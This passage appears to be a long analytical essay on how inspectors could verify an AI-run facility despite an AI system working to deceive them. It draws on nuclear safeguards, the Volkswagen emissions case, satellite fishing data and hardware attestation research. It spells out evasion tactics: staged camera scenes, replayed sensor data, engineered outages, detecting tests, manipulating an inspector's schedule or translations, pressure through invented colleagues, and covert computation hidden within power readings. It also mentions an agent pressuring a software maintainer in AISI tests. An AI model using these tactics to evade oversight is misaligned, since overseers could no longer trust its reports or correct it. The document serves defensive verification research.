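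By November 2026, after a second war that began in February, inspectors still had no access to the sites that mattered most. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that they had visited the Bushehr power plant in September but no other facility. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that the IAEA could not verify the location or condition of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or locate another 8,599.6 kg of less enriched material. Both figures are for what Iran had before the June 2025 attacks.

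The IAEA says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted some of this material. As Tabnak points out, that does not prove that Iran has. After a break in continuity, the inspector cannot support either conclusion, whether the host caused the break or the inspectors left for their own safety. To recover, she has to find and measure all the material again, and even then she may not learn where it was during the break.

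An AI system with something to hide might therefore prefer an outage to a forgery, because a well-timed power cut could look like an accident. The IAEA's 2022 glossary offers a partial answer. Its list of possible anomalies includes denied access, evidence of tampering with equipment and failure to meet an inspection objective "regardless of the reason". The water inspector could adopt the same rule and treat any gap in the record as a reason to re-examine the reserve at the utility's expense, so that the system would gain less from causing one.

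### A signed picture of a staged scene

The IAEA calls data trustworthy if they come from the intended source, nobody changed them on the way, and they belong to a particular time. A good signature can establish all of this, but even if the instruments stay in place and nobody opens the seals, it cannot show that what was in front of the sensor was real.

The AI system might have someone place a screen in front of the inspector's camera and play last month's video of a full storeroom. The camera photographs the screen, adds today's date and signs the image. The signature is valid and the date is correct, since the camera did take that picture today. Numbering the images prevents the system from resending an old file, but not from showing the camera old footage.

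Other sensors have the same weakness. Tolk and Zendel assume that an adversary can place radiation sources or shielding near a sample to change what a detector measures. The IAEA's 2011 equipment list includes a laser range finder, then under development, to detect tampering in front of a camera's lens. The range finder would detect a screen half a metre away if the far wall should be twenty metres away, but it would not reveal that a row of containers at the right distance was empty.

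The available defences try to increase the physical work of staging a scene, or to leave the system too little time to do it.

### Overlapping views

A screen that fools one camera will be visible to a second camera behind or beside the screen. If the two views overlap, the forger has to make them agree, including the shadows and the moment a person walks from one view into the other. Storage areas monitored by the IAEA typically have two or more cameras that together cover the whole space.

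Extra cameras do little against convincing dummies, because a good fake container looks real from every side. A sensor that measures a different property helps more. The IAEA checks canisters of radioactive waste with neutron and gamma detectors, and combines their data with images that show each canister's identity number. To monitor the power of a research reactor, it can measure the temperature and flow of the cooling water, so the result does not depend on radiation. The water inspector could similarly pair a level gauge with a pressure sensor at the bottom of the reserve.

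Overlap works only if the inspector, or someone she trusts, chooses the positions and installs the devices. If the AI system mounts the cameras, it can leave a blind spot that every view shares. The devices may also share a source of failure, such as a single gateway that carries every gauge's readings or, less obviously, the lighting. An AI system that controls the lights can make every camera useless by turning them off. The IAEA developed a battery-powered lamp as a backup in case the lighting is lost.

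### Random challenges

The inspector can also change something at a moment the system cannot predict and check that the change appears in the reading, since an old recording will not show it. For example, she might switch on her own lamp in the storeroom, or open a small valve and watch the level fall.

Control engineers call a continuous version of this *physical watermarking*, which dates to 2009 work by Mo and Sinopoli. It addresses *replay attacks*, in which an attacker records a sensor's normal output and plays it back, much as Stuxnet gave operators readings that looked normal. The defender adds small random changes to the plant's controls and looks for their effects in the sensor's readings.

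Suppose the inspector can predict the gauge's reading at step k, and call her prediction ŷₖ. She makes a small random change wₖ to the flow, and each unit of change moves the reading by b. A true reading is then

yₖ = ŷₖ + b·wₖ + vₖ,

where vₖ is ordinary noise with variance σ². She subtracts everything she expected:

rₖ = yₖ − ŷₖ − b·wₖ.

If the reading is true, only the noise remains. If it comes from a recording that otherwise fits her prediction, it contains the effect of an old change w′ₖ instead of the current one, so that

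rₖ = b·(w′ₖ − wₖ) + vₖ.

If the changes are independent and have variance s², the variance of rₖ rises from σ² to σ² + 2b²s².

When the changes move the reading about as much as noise does (bs = σ), the variance triples. Suppose the noise and the changes follow normal distributions, and the inspector sets her test to give a false alarm 1% of the time. With 20 readings, she would catch a replay about 90% of the time. If she halved the size of the changes, her chance of catching it would fall to about 20%, and she would need roughly 150 readings to get back to 90%.

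Larger changes catch a forger sooner but disturb the plant more. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2019), in *An Online Approach to Physical Watermark Design*, look for the best trade-off between control performance and detection. Their method works even when the defender does not know the plant's characteristics beforehand, because it learns them while the plant runs. They prove that the watermark it produces converges to the best one.

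Watermarking suits a defender who runs the plant and suspects an outsider of interfering with the sensors. The water inspector instead suspects the AI system that runs the pumps. If she asks it to add wₖ to the flow, it learns wₖ and can add b·wₖ to an invented reading, which would pass her test every time. She therefore needs a valve that the AI system neither controls nor maintains, with its own sealed source of random numbers.

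Even then, the system may be able to tell from its own flow meters what her valve has just done. Water moves slowly, so a computer would have plenty of time to calculate a false reading to match. The challenge becomes much stronger if her gauge also signs its readings at the sensor, because the system then has to make the water around the gauge rise or fall by the right amount at short notice, instead of just sending a number. If the reserve is large, that may be harder than keeping it full.

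### A tag inside the scene

In an online discussion of ARC's work on sensor tampering, one commenter proposed a cryptographic safeguard for a scenario in which an AI system might steal a diamond from a vault and make the camera show it still in place. A small tag hidden in the diamond would hold a secret key and run on incoming light. A laser would continually send the tag new challenges, and the tag would answer with flashes that prove it has the key without revealing it. A high-speed camera would record the flashes.

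A recording would fail because the challenges keep changing. To deceive the camera, the system would have to extract the key, move the tag into a fake scene, or redirect the light travelling to and from it. It would also have to make the switch between two frames. The commenter thought this possible in principle but extremely hard to do in a small fraction of a second.

The camera's speed limits the time available for the switch but reveals little about where the tag is afterwards. At 1,000 frames a second, frames are a millisecond apart, and light travels 300 km in that time. A system that had managed to redirect the light could in principle move the diamond up to 150 km away and still relay the tag's answers before the next frame. The inspector could reduce this distance by timing the laser's round trip. To confirm that the tag is within 15 metres, she would have to detect a delay of about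 100 nanoseconds.

A reply in the same discussion named the tagging as the weak point. Cryptography helps a great deal against a system that intercepts signals on their way to a data centre, but a tag proves only that the tag is present. It shows that the diamond is present only if someone put the tag in the real diamond and it can't be removed intact. A tag that destroys its key when someone tampers with it needs a sensor to detect the tampering, and the system might deceive that sensor too.

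Tags work for separate objects, such as fuel containers or the inspector's own gauge, but not for the water in a reserve. The inspector could put a tag on a float and check its height, but the system could pass that test by holding up the float. Whoever fits or later replaces a tag also has to be independent of the system. If the utility's AI system orders the tags, schedules the technician and reports which have failed, it has many chances to get a working tag onto the wrong object.

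## What can inspectors learn by measuring from outside or going in person?

A tag or a gauge inside the utility depends on what the AI system does around it. An inspector can avoid some of that dependence by measuring something the site gives off, such as heat or exhaust, from a place the system does not run. She can also visit in person when the system does not expect her. Outside measurement has exposed large gaps in official records of car emissions and fishing, although in both cases people controlled the records.

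### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Regulators in the United States test a car's exhaust in a laboratory, where the car drives on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected these sequences. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, the software ran the emission controls properly during a test and reduced them on the road. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides (NOx), which contribute to smog and lung disease.

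The laboratory's instruments were accurate and Volkswagen did not control them, but their results were misleading because the car changed its emissions during the test. The utility's AI system could similarly mislead inspectors by supplying good water only during an inspection.

Engineers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing cars on the road. European researchers had already found that diesel cars in real driving emitted, on average, four to seven times their NOx limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-governmental organisation, hired the university to test diesels on American roads, where the law did not require such cars to pass a road test.

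*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes tests of three cars. The engineers rented two from separate agencies and got the third from a private owner, so the manufacturers had little chance to prepare them. A portable on-board instrument measured the exhaust continuously over five routes in California, from city streets to a mountain road. Two of the cars also went through the official test at California's laboratory.

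| Car | NOx in the laboratory, as a multiple of the limit | NOx on the road, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| A | About 0.5 | 15 to 35 |
| B | About 0.4 | 5 to 20 |
| C | No test | 1 or less, but about 10 on the mountain road |

On the road, car A emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx as it did in the laboratory. The test conditions and the measuring instrument were unlikely to explain the difference. The official test includes a cold start, when cars usually emit more, whereas the road tests began with warm engines. The engineers had checked the portable instrument against the laboratory's equipment. Car C, which had the same type of emission control as car B, mostly stayed within the limit on the same routes.

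The measurements still could not show why cars A and B did so badly. Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to the three cars and did not name the makes, though WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) later identified the two worst as Volkswagens. A gap between laboratory and road emissions does not prove cheating. ICCT (2017) reports that light-duty diesels that had passed their laboratory tests emitted an average of 2.3 times the limit in real driving.

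Finding the cause took regulators more than a year. They tested cars themselves and asked Volkswagen increasingly detailed questions. The U.S. Department of Justice says that for over 18 months, employees replied with data and presentations that pointed to innocent technical faults. In 2014 the company's engineers made the software better at recognising a test by having it monitor the steering wheel, which hardly turns when a car is tested on rollers. They told regulators that this update would improve durability and emissions.

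Volkswagen admitted the truth in September 2015, after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California demanded an explanation, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. A court later convicted the company of three felonies, one of them for destroying documents.

The road tests were cheap given the size of the case they started. The project award was about $69,000 (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), and about 590,000 cars had the cheating software (EPA, *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*). Volkswagen's settlement required it to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable instrument. This is better than laboratory testing alone, but the inspected company runs the tests, so outsiders still need to repeat them with cars they choose.

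### Fishing vessels on radar

Many ships broadcast their identity and position by radio, using a device called the automatic identification system (AIS). It is meant to prevent collisions, but researchers and governments also use it to track fishing fleets. For an inspector, AIS is a channel that the crew controls, because they can switch it off or falsify the ship's position.

*Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* (Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues, 2024) compared these broadcasts with satellite radar, which detects ships at night and through cloud. The researchers analysed images from 2017 to 2021 covering more than 15% of the ocean, mostly near coasts, and checked the ships in them against 53 billion AIS positions. Between 72% and 76% of the industrial fishing vessels had no matching AIS position, compared with 21–30% of other vessels.

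Including the vessels missing from AIS changes the map of where fishing happens. In AIS data alone, Europe and Asia appear to fish about equally, but 70% of the fishing vessels detected by radar were in Asia. From 2017 to 2019, fishing vessels were most concentrated off the west coast of the Korean Peninsula, where earlier maps had not shown them. Their concentration there peaked each May, while China had a ban on fishing in its own waters.

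These vessels, which Paolo and colleagues call "not publicly tracked", were not necessarily hiding. Rules on AIS vary with a vessel's country, size and activity, and many vessels are not required to carry it. Satellites receive the signals poorly in some crowded waters, and governments can restrict the data that stations on shore collect.

Other studies give some idea of how much of this is deliberate. *Hot spots of unseen fishing vessels* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2022) looked for AIS gaps that poor reception could not easily explain. It found more than 55,000 suspected switch-offs far from shore between 2017 and 2019, which hid up to 6% of the activity of vessels that had AIS. *Unseen overlap between fishing vessels and top predators in the northeast Pacific* (Welch, Clavelle and colleagues, 2024) attributes most of the missing activity in that region to technical problems and only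 11–16% to switching off. These figures cover different waters and vessels from the radar study, so one cannot simply be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that switching off accounts for a small part of the missing three-quarters.

Even a crew that switches off its AIS may have a lawful reason, such as keeping pirates or rival boats away. Off Alaska, many switch-offs came from American trawlers that the US government follows through a separate system their rivals cannot read. But the *Oyang 77* switched off its AIS nine times beside Argentina's waters before the Argentine coast guard caught it fishing illegally inside them.

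A missing report is much better evidence where the law requires reporting. The University of Montpellier's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* notes that untracked vessels were also found in protected areas of the European Union, where broadcasting is mandatory. An inspector of an AI-run facility should therefore settle in advance what the system has to report. Otherwise she may find a truck at the gate that appears in no record, and the system can reply that it was never told to record trucks.

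Outside measurement can also clear people of suspicion. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (2025) found industrial fishing in 47% of coastal protected areas. But *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (2025) looked only at strictly protected areas and found an average of one vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, although many people had assumed that poaching was common there. AIS could not have settled the matter because poachers would not broadcast their positions.

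### Estimating what both channels missed

Radar misses vessels too. To measure how many, Paolo and colleagues checked whether ships broadcasting nearby appeared in each image. Radar detected more than 95% of vessels over 50 metres long and about 80% of those between 25 and 50 metres, but missed most of those under 15 metres.

The same comparison lets an inspector estimate how much both channels missed. Suppose the utility's gate log lists 60 trucks, her roadside camera records 50, and 30 appear in both. The camera recorded half of the trucks in the log. If it also recorded half of all trucks, there were about 100 in total. The log and the camera together contain 80 different trucks, so about 20 went unrecorded.

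The estimate assumes that the camera is equally likely to miss logged and unlogged trucks. If the system sends its unlogged trucks along a back road, the true number will be higher than the estimate. The inspector can check for this by moving the camera without telling the system.

### Why the cars and ships could not hide

A car's NOx emissions and a ship's radar reflection would both have been difficult to fake. A car's software can display a false NOx reading, but it can lower the reading of an instrument in the exhaust only by making the car burn fuel differently or clean the gas, and a car that always does so complies with the law. A steel ship reflects radar regardless of what its crew broadcasts. In both cases, the people measuring also controlled their own instruments and could compare the results with the official channel.

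Volkswagen's cars passed California's laboratory tests mainly because their software could detect when a test was under way. The laboratory's instruments were accurate, and Volkswagen could not tamper with them. The software did not detect tests done on the road with portable equipment. An AI system that ran a car might detect these too, for instance from the weight of the equipment. An inspector could respond by measuring emissions from the roadside as cars pass.

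The satellites lacked this advantage. Each repeats its track every 12 days, so a captain could work out when it would pass overhead. But to stay out of the picture, he would have to stop fishing and leave the area each time, and most captains had no reason to bother. A single AI system that directed a whole fleet could plan around every pass, and might decide it was worth losing the fishing time to avoid being seen. Images that an inspector orders at short notice from other satellites would be harder to plan for.

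An AI system is also less likely than a ship's crew to forget a channel. Welch and colleagues describe a fishing vessel that went silent but left a beacon on its fishing gear broadcasting, which revealed a meeting with a refrigerated cargo ship. The meeting turned out to be authorised. An inspector should still look for records like the beacon's, which exist for some other purpose, but she should expect fewer of them from a system that keeps an inventory of everything that transmits.

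### Arriving without notice

Much of what an inspector needs to see is not visible from outside, so she has to go in. How much a surprise visit helps depends on how long it takes to fix what she would find. Suppose the utility's 10,000-cubic-metre reserve is empty and the pumps can add 500 cubic metres an hour. The system can fill the reserve if it has a day's notice, but only a tenth of it in two hours.

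The system can learn that an inspector is coming even if she makes no appointment. It might read her hotel booking, car hire or office calendar, or see her through a camera on the approach road. To limit the warning, she can roll dice each morning to decide whether to visit that day, and tell only those who need to know.

Random timing should also keep the chance of a visit from dropping just after an inspection, as it does with a fixed annual date. If an inspector has a 1 in 50 chance of visiting each day, a visit tomorrow is equally likely whether or not she came today. That averages about seven visits a year, with only a 0.06% chance of a year without one. With an average of one visit a year, chosen the same way, that chance is 37%, so random timing needs more visits than a fixed calendar to make a visit each year nearly certain.

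Once inside, the inspector should choose the route herself and decide late. A map from the city's planning office may show buildings that the system's tour leaves out. Walking around a building and comparing its outside length with the rooms she has seen can reveal a space that nobody mentioned. Going back to a room an hour later also helps, because a scene staged for her may not last.

### Carrying the samples

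A sample is direct evidence that the inspector can take away, but it remains good evidence only if nobody swaps it on the way. If she is worried about lead in the water, for example, she rinses her own bottles, fills them herself from taps she picks, and closes each with a numbered seal. She carries them by hand and records everyone who holds them afterwards.

She then splits each sample in three. She sends one part to each of two laboratories that share no owner or software, and keeps the third in her own locked cupboard. If the laboratories disagree, she sends the third part to another laboratory and goes by the majority. But she must mix the water well before splitting it, or the parts may differ for innocent reasons.

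The AI system might still reach both laboratories' results, for example through a reporting service they both use. The inspector can guard against this with *blind controls*, bottles she prepares herself that look like the others. Suppose she sends ten bottles, three with lead she added and seven from the utility that also contain lead. To hide the contamination without exposing itself, the system must report lead in her three and none in the other seven. If it cannot tell the bottles apart, its chance of picking the right three is 1 in 120.

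Her controls have to match the utility's water in every other respect, or their chemistry will identify them as controls. She should keep the list of bottle numbers on paper, and only she should know it.

### Talking to staff

People who work at a site can describe things that no instrument records, but the Volkswagen case shows the risk of relying on them. The employees who dealt with regulators knew about the software and hid it, and a number of engineers and managers took part in the deception over nearly ten years. The regulators made more progress by asking specific questions that they could test against their own measurements.

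Honest staff at an AI-run utility can still mislead an inspector if they know only what the system reports. A manager who says the reserve was full in March may have read that on a screen, in which case his answer only repeats the system's own record. A mechanic who says he stood on the dry floor of the reserve that month gives the inspector a source independent of the system. It is therefore useful to follow up any answer by asking how the person knows.

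An inspector should speak to people separately, away from company phones and microphones, and ask about things they handled or saw. She should also ask who has recently left, since former staff may have less to fear from the system or the company.

### How an AI system could shape the visit

An inspector who goes in person still depends on services that an AI system may run. If the system controls her appointments, it can delay the visit until the reserve is full. Navigation software can send her to the new treatment plant by a road that avoids the old one. An interpreting service can translate a worker's "we drained it" as "we cleaned it". At the site, the system can hold a door shut for ten minutes or announce a gas leak in the building she wants to enter.

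The inspector can easily avoid most of these problems if she plans ahead. She can bring a paper map, a human interpreter, a mechanical key and her own gas detector. If she cannot bring an interpreter, she can record the conversation and have someone else translate it later. She should write down the length and cause of each delay, and count any place she could not enter as having failed inspection. One stuck door means little, but a delay before every room that turns out to be in order would suggest that someone or something was getting the rooms ready.

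A system may also pressure the inspector through invented people, as the agent in AISI's tests did with a software maintainer. For example, a supposed colleague might call and ask her to come back next week. Before acting on the request, she can call her office on a number she already has.

### What changes when the system has hands

Inspecting a site from outside or in person is much easier if the AI system has no *physical agents*, meaning robots or people that act on its instructions. It can still operate whatever is built into the site, such as pumps, valves, lights and locks, but it cannot carry a container, swap a bottle, paint over a stain or put a false wall in a storeroom. Once an inspector reaches the right place and can look for herself and use her own test kit, the system can do little to affect what she finds, so its best chance is to keep her from getting there.

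A system that directs many robots can rearrange the site during the visit. Suppose that hiding a fault at any one place would take one robot 20 hours, and the inspector arrives half an hour after choosing where to go. If robots can share the work perfectly, ten would finish only a quarter of it before she arrived. Forty could finish it at whichever place she picked, so choosing at random would no longer help.

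She can raise the number of robots the system needs. If five inspectors choose five places at the same moment, it needs 200, and if they can arrive in 15 minutes instead of 30, it needs 400. Extra robots also cannot speed up some steps, such as waiting for concrete to set. A simpler measure is to require every robot and vehicle to stop when inspectors arrive, and to have a colleague watch from outside for anything that moves. Inspectors can also count the robots, and an unexplained increase is a reason to send more people.

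A system without robots can still hire people to change what an inspector finds on site. It can pay a haulage firm to deliver water the night before a visit, and the drivers need not know why. But unlike robots that report only to the system, the drivers can tell the inspector what they did, and the firm has its own invoices and bank records. Splitting a deception into small, innocent-looking jobs keeps each worker from understanding it, but an inspector who talks to enough of them can work out what the jobs were for.

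An inspector's ability to inspect a system in person depends partly on how much physical work people have handed over to AI. ARC's swarm of tiny machines is the extreme case of a system with physical agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face worked only through computers, so investigators could have walked up to any machine they wanted to examine.

### What outside measurement cannot show

Measurement from outside works best for things that are hard to move or conceal, such as heat, mass, movement and emissions. It misses small quantities, just as the radar misses small boats. It also tends to detect things without showing what they are for. The radar images show a ship's position and approximate length, but not whether its nets are in the water. Paolo and colleagues used a neural network to classify vessels as fishing or not from their length and surroundings, with about 90% accuracy.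 Someone would still have to check a vessel's licence, and probably go aboard, to learn whether it was fishing illegally.

Intentions are even harder to establish from outside. The road tests showed how much NOx the cars emitted, but a faulty part could in principle have produced the same readings. Regulators established that Volkswagen had cheated only after further tests, questions and finally an admission. Prosecutors then described meetings where managers approved the software and encouraged staff to conceal it, which no exhaust measurement could have revealed.

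The equivalent evidence for an AI system is in its computations, which give off very little that an outsider can interpret. Inspectors can measure power use and network traffic to narrow down how much computing a data centre does. But its computers may give off much the same heat whether they are forecasting demand for water or predicting which taps the inspector will test.

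## Can the computers that run the AI be checked from outside?

The inspector could start with the data that the utility's computers report about their own activity. An operating system can list the programs it is running, and AI chips keep counters of their activity, temperature and power use. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine such counters, read once a second, to recognise *training*, the process that creates or changes a model. Its classifier was about 98% accurate, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest cases when someone had disguised the work.

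Even a perfect classifier needs accurate counter readings, and these reach the inspector through software on the machine she is checking. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) warn in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* that an operator can falsify the readings or replay old ones. An AI system that administers the machine could do the same, and could also omit a program from the list of programs it shows her.

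She therefore needs evidence from something the system does not administer, such as a component inside the chip or a meter on the power cable. Measurements taken further from the chip are harder for software to interfere with, but she learns less from them about what the machine is computing.

### Measured boot and attestation

Some chips contain a small security component that the rest of the machine cannot reprogram. The manufacturer gives this component a secret *root key* and publishes a certificate that lets anyone check signatures made with that key. The key is meant to stay inside the component.

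In a process called *measured boot*, a short piece of permanent code runs when the machine starts and computes the hash of the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on through the built-in software and the operating system. The designers can extend the chain to the AI model's *weights*, the numbers it learned in training. The security component combines the hashes into a single *measurement*, just as a hash chain combines the entries in a log. Software can add to the measurement but cannot reset it without restarting the machine, so a program cannot erase the record of what loaded before it.

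In *remote attestation*, the inspector sends the machine a new random number. The component signs the number together with the measurement to produce a *quote*. She checks that the signature comes from a certified chip, that the quote contains her number, and that the measurement matches the one she calculated from the software she approved. Without the new number, the AI system could save a quote from when the machine ran approved software and send it again later.

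A related feature, *secure boot*, stops a chip from starting system software that lacks an approved signature. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose using it to make AI chips run software that keeps records. The chips would then sign certificates showing which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an output. Developers have released a limited version of this as open source. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers Nvidia's H100 the most relevant product today because its protected environment is on the AI chip itself, but concludes that using such environments to enforce rules on AI still requires research.

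A quote shows what the machine loaded when it started. It does not show that the approved software has no flaws that would let someone take control afterwards, or that the tools used to build it were sound. Each quote covers only one chip, so the inspector needs one from every chip in the building, and her list of chips has to come from a source other than the AI system's inventory.

The scheme also fails if someone extracts the attestation key, because anyone who holds it can sign a false quote that passes all the inspector's checks. SecurityWeek reports that in 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech with physical access to the server extracted keys from the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors and could also defeat Nvidia's protections for AI chips. Some of the keys came from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025).

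Such flaws are expensive to remove, because manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware after they have sold it. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. They suspect that current chips' security features would not withstand an attack by a determined state, partly because the same chip has to be fast and secure, and customers pay mainly for speed.

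### Management controllers

Many servers contain a second, much smaller computer called a management controller. It has its own processor, its own software and often its own network connection, and it keeps working when the main machine is off. Staff use it to restart servers, read temperatures and reinstall software remotely. Engineers call this "out-of-band" access because it bypasses the main operating system.

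A server's management controller gives the inspector an out-of-band channel only if the AI system does not administer it. In a large data centre, automated software may hold the controllers' passwords, and in an AI-run facility that software could be the AI system. Attackers have also exploited flaws in these controllers, and someone who takes one over may be able to falsify its readings and change the server's software from below the operating system.

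The inspector should test whether the controller is out of the system's reach. She can have an engineer try to log in to it from every account the AI system uses. She can also tell the controller to switch off a server and check that the power drops on a meter she brought herself. A controller that passes both tests could still have an unknown flaw, but she cannot rely on one that fails either test.

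### Network taps

An AI system has to send data out to affect anything outside its own machines. A *network tap* copies that data as it passes. On an optical cable, the tap can be a passive splitter, a piece of glass that diverts part of the light into another fibre. The splitter has no software for the AI system to attack, although the recorder connected to that fibre does.

Traffic leaving a data centre is usually encrypted, so a tap on the outside cable would copy mostly unreadable data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing a device just inside the point where encryption ends. The device would hash all content entering or leaving. The operator would store the content, and the inspector would receive only the hashes. The inspector would later pick some hashes at random, and the operator would have to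 produce the matching data for a separate facility to check. A few thousand random checks would probably expose misreporting that affects one record in a thousand.

The design is for two parties that distrust each other. A state might fear that the inspector's equipment is copying its secrets, so splitters let the operator read everything sent to the inspector and recompute the hashes, but not change them. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The device also rewrites parts of the traffic that could carry hidden messages, such as arbitrary numbers in packet headers and the exact timing of packets. Both sides help generate the random numbers it uses for this.

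Cankaya and colleagues have not built the device, but they expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device would make it hard to smuggle the results of undeclared work out through the tapped cables, but it would not prevent the work itself. It also relies on physical monitoring to rule out other cables or transmitters.

At the utility, a tap could reveal an order to a haulage firm for water on the night before an inspection. The inspector would also want taps between the chips to learn what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues say the most thorough taps would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips, because some of the links are built into the same package.

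### Power and heat

A sensor around a power cable can measure the current a computer draws without relying on the computer to report it. Gargiulo and Kulp attached a fast probe to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings. Their classifier distinguished training from *inference* (running a finished model) and from work unrelated to AI with 97% accuracy, even for models that were not among the examples used to build it. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A version of the classifier strengthened against disguises caught at least 99% of the training for three of the four, even though the examples used to build it did not include the disguise being tested.

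An inspector cannot collect examples of every possible disguise. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a method that needs no such examples. It learns what the GPU's supply current looks like during declared work and raises an alarm at anything else. On one H200 running a small model, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden between stretches of declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

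The method depends on the quality of its recordings of declared work. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor no longer detected any of the best-hidden training. It raised no extra false alarms that would have suggested a problem. A test with undisguised training would not have exposed the problem either, because the monitor still flagged that training.

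An AI system that runs the machine during the recordings could corrupt them in this way. The inspector should therefore load the software herself and make the recordings before she gives the system control. She also needs to record over several sessions, because with recordings from only one session, 29% of the same declared work triggered false alarms on other days.

A meter at the edge of a building measures many chips at once, so it gives less detail about each. Large training runs can still stand out because thousands of chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with each cycle. In simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, a program that looked for this rhythm detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter had to take at least two readings a second, each averaged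 over no more than half a second.

The best disguise tested varied the amount of work in each step. It hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but a full day of monitoring still caught 87% of the runs. In small experiments, this disguise required 93% more computation to train a model equally well. Nobody has yet tested the detector on a real facility. A large battery between the chips and the meter could smooth out the rhythm in the power draw, and ordinary software that repeats a task every second could trigger a false alarm.

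Inspectors can make a second estimate of the total power by measuring heat, because nearly all the electricity a computer uses ends up as heat. For example, racks drawing 100 kilowatts warm 2.4 litres of cooling water per second by about 10°C. If the water carries away much more heat than the metered electricity could produce, the inspector should look for another power supply. Heat spreads too slowly to show a pattern that repeats every second, so it is useful mainly for checking the total.

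### Comparing declared with observed computation

The inspector has to convert that total into an amount of computation, which is difficult because the energy an operation uses depends on the data, the number format and the chip's settings. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements from Nvidia A100 chips to calculate how much undeclared computation could go undetected in a power reading.

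Suppose the utility's AI system runs on one A100 and declares that it used 40% of the chip's capacity over an hour, in 16-bit arithmetic. The chip can do 312 trillion such operations a second, so the declared work averages about 125 trillion a second. Each operation uses between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), so this work draws between 137 and 273 watts. Everything else on the card adds between 60 and 101 watts. If the declaration is true, the card could therefore draw anything from 197 to 374 watts, and a reading of 374 would give the inspector no reason to object.

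A dishonest system could do the declared work with as little energy as possible, keep the overhead low and spend the other 177 watts on hidden work. The hidden operations that need the least energy use 8-bit arithmetic and take 0.51 picojoules each, so 177 watts can power 347 trillion of them a second, or 111% of the chip's capacity in the declared format. This can exceed 100% because the chip does 8-bit operations twice as fast as operations in the declared format, and the declared work leaves it free 60% of the time.

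In general, if the declared work runs at D operations a second, the hidden work that the power reading allows is at most

((r_high − r_low) × D + ΔP) / r_hidden

operations a second. Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest possible costs of a declared operation, ΔP is the uncertainty in the overhead, and r_hidden is the lowest cost of a hidden operation. The hidden work also has to fit into the chip's free time. The table applies the formula to the utility's chip as the inspector learns or assumes more.

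| What the inspector knows or assumes, each row adding to the last | Power that could pay for hidden work | Lowest cost of a hidden operation | Possible hidden work, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total power and the declared number format | 177 W | 0.51 pJ | 111% |
| The cost of the declared work, to within 0.05 pJ, from re-running it | 47 W | 0.51 pJ | 30% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much as the AI computations measured | 47 W | 2.53 pJ | 6% |
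| The chip stayed loaded throughout, so its overhead was never that of a cold chip | 38 W | 2.53 pJ | 5% |

The 40% in this example is close to the worst case when the inspector knows only the power and the number format. Across all levels of declared use, Kimpson and colleagues put the limit at 116% when the inspector knows only those two things, and at 5.9% with every restriction in the table. These limits are deliberately pessimistic because they assume everything favours the cheat at once. But when the researchers matched the energy use of honest and cheating runs, the cheating runs still did hidden work equal to up to 41% of a chip's capacity.

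The lower figures also depend on knowing the chip's clock speed. If the inspector re-runs the work at one speed and the AI system ran it at another, the amounts of energy used are not comparable, and the limit stays near 100%. According to Kimpson and colleagues, no method for checking the clock is ready for use against an operator who might cheat.

Even 5% of a chip's computing power may be too much for an inspector to overlook. That is about 15 trillion operations a second. A model with 30 billion weights needs roughly 60 billion operations to produce one token, so it could produce about 250 tokens a second on the hidden 5% if arithmetic were the only limit. A system could plan how to mislead an inspector with far fewer. Power measurement is therefore much better suited to finding large training runs than small amounts of hidden reasoning.

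### Re-running a random sample

The calculation above assumes that the declared work happened. To check this, the inspector can pick some of it at random and repeat it on her own hardware. She needs the model, the inputs and the settings. The system must also give her a commitment to the outputs before it knows which work she will pick.

However, identical results are hard to get. Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and the inspector can repeat those choices by using the same *seed*, the number from which a computer generates its random sequence. But *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) explains that small hardware and software effects often change the output even with the same seed. A system could blame this noise for a difference it caused deliberately.

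*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) handles the noise by comparing each token with the one a trusted copy of the model would choose from the same seed. The seed leaves few acceptable tokens at each step, so a provider has little room to substitute another model or alter the output. The software is public and works with vLLM, a common program for running language models.

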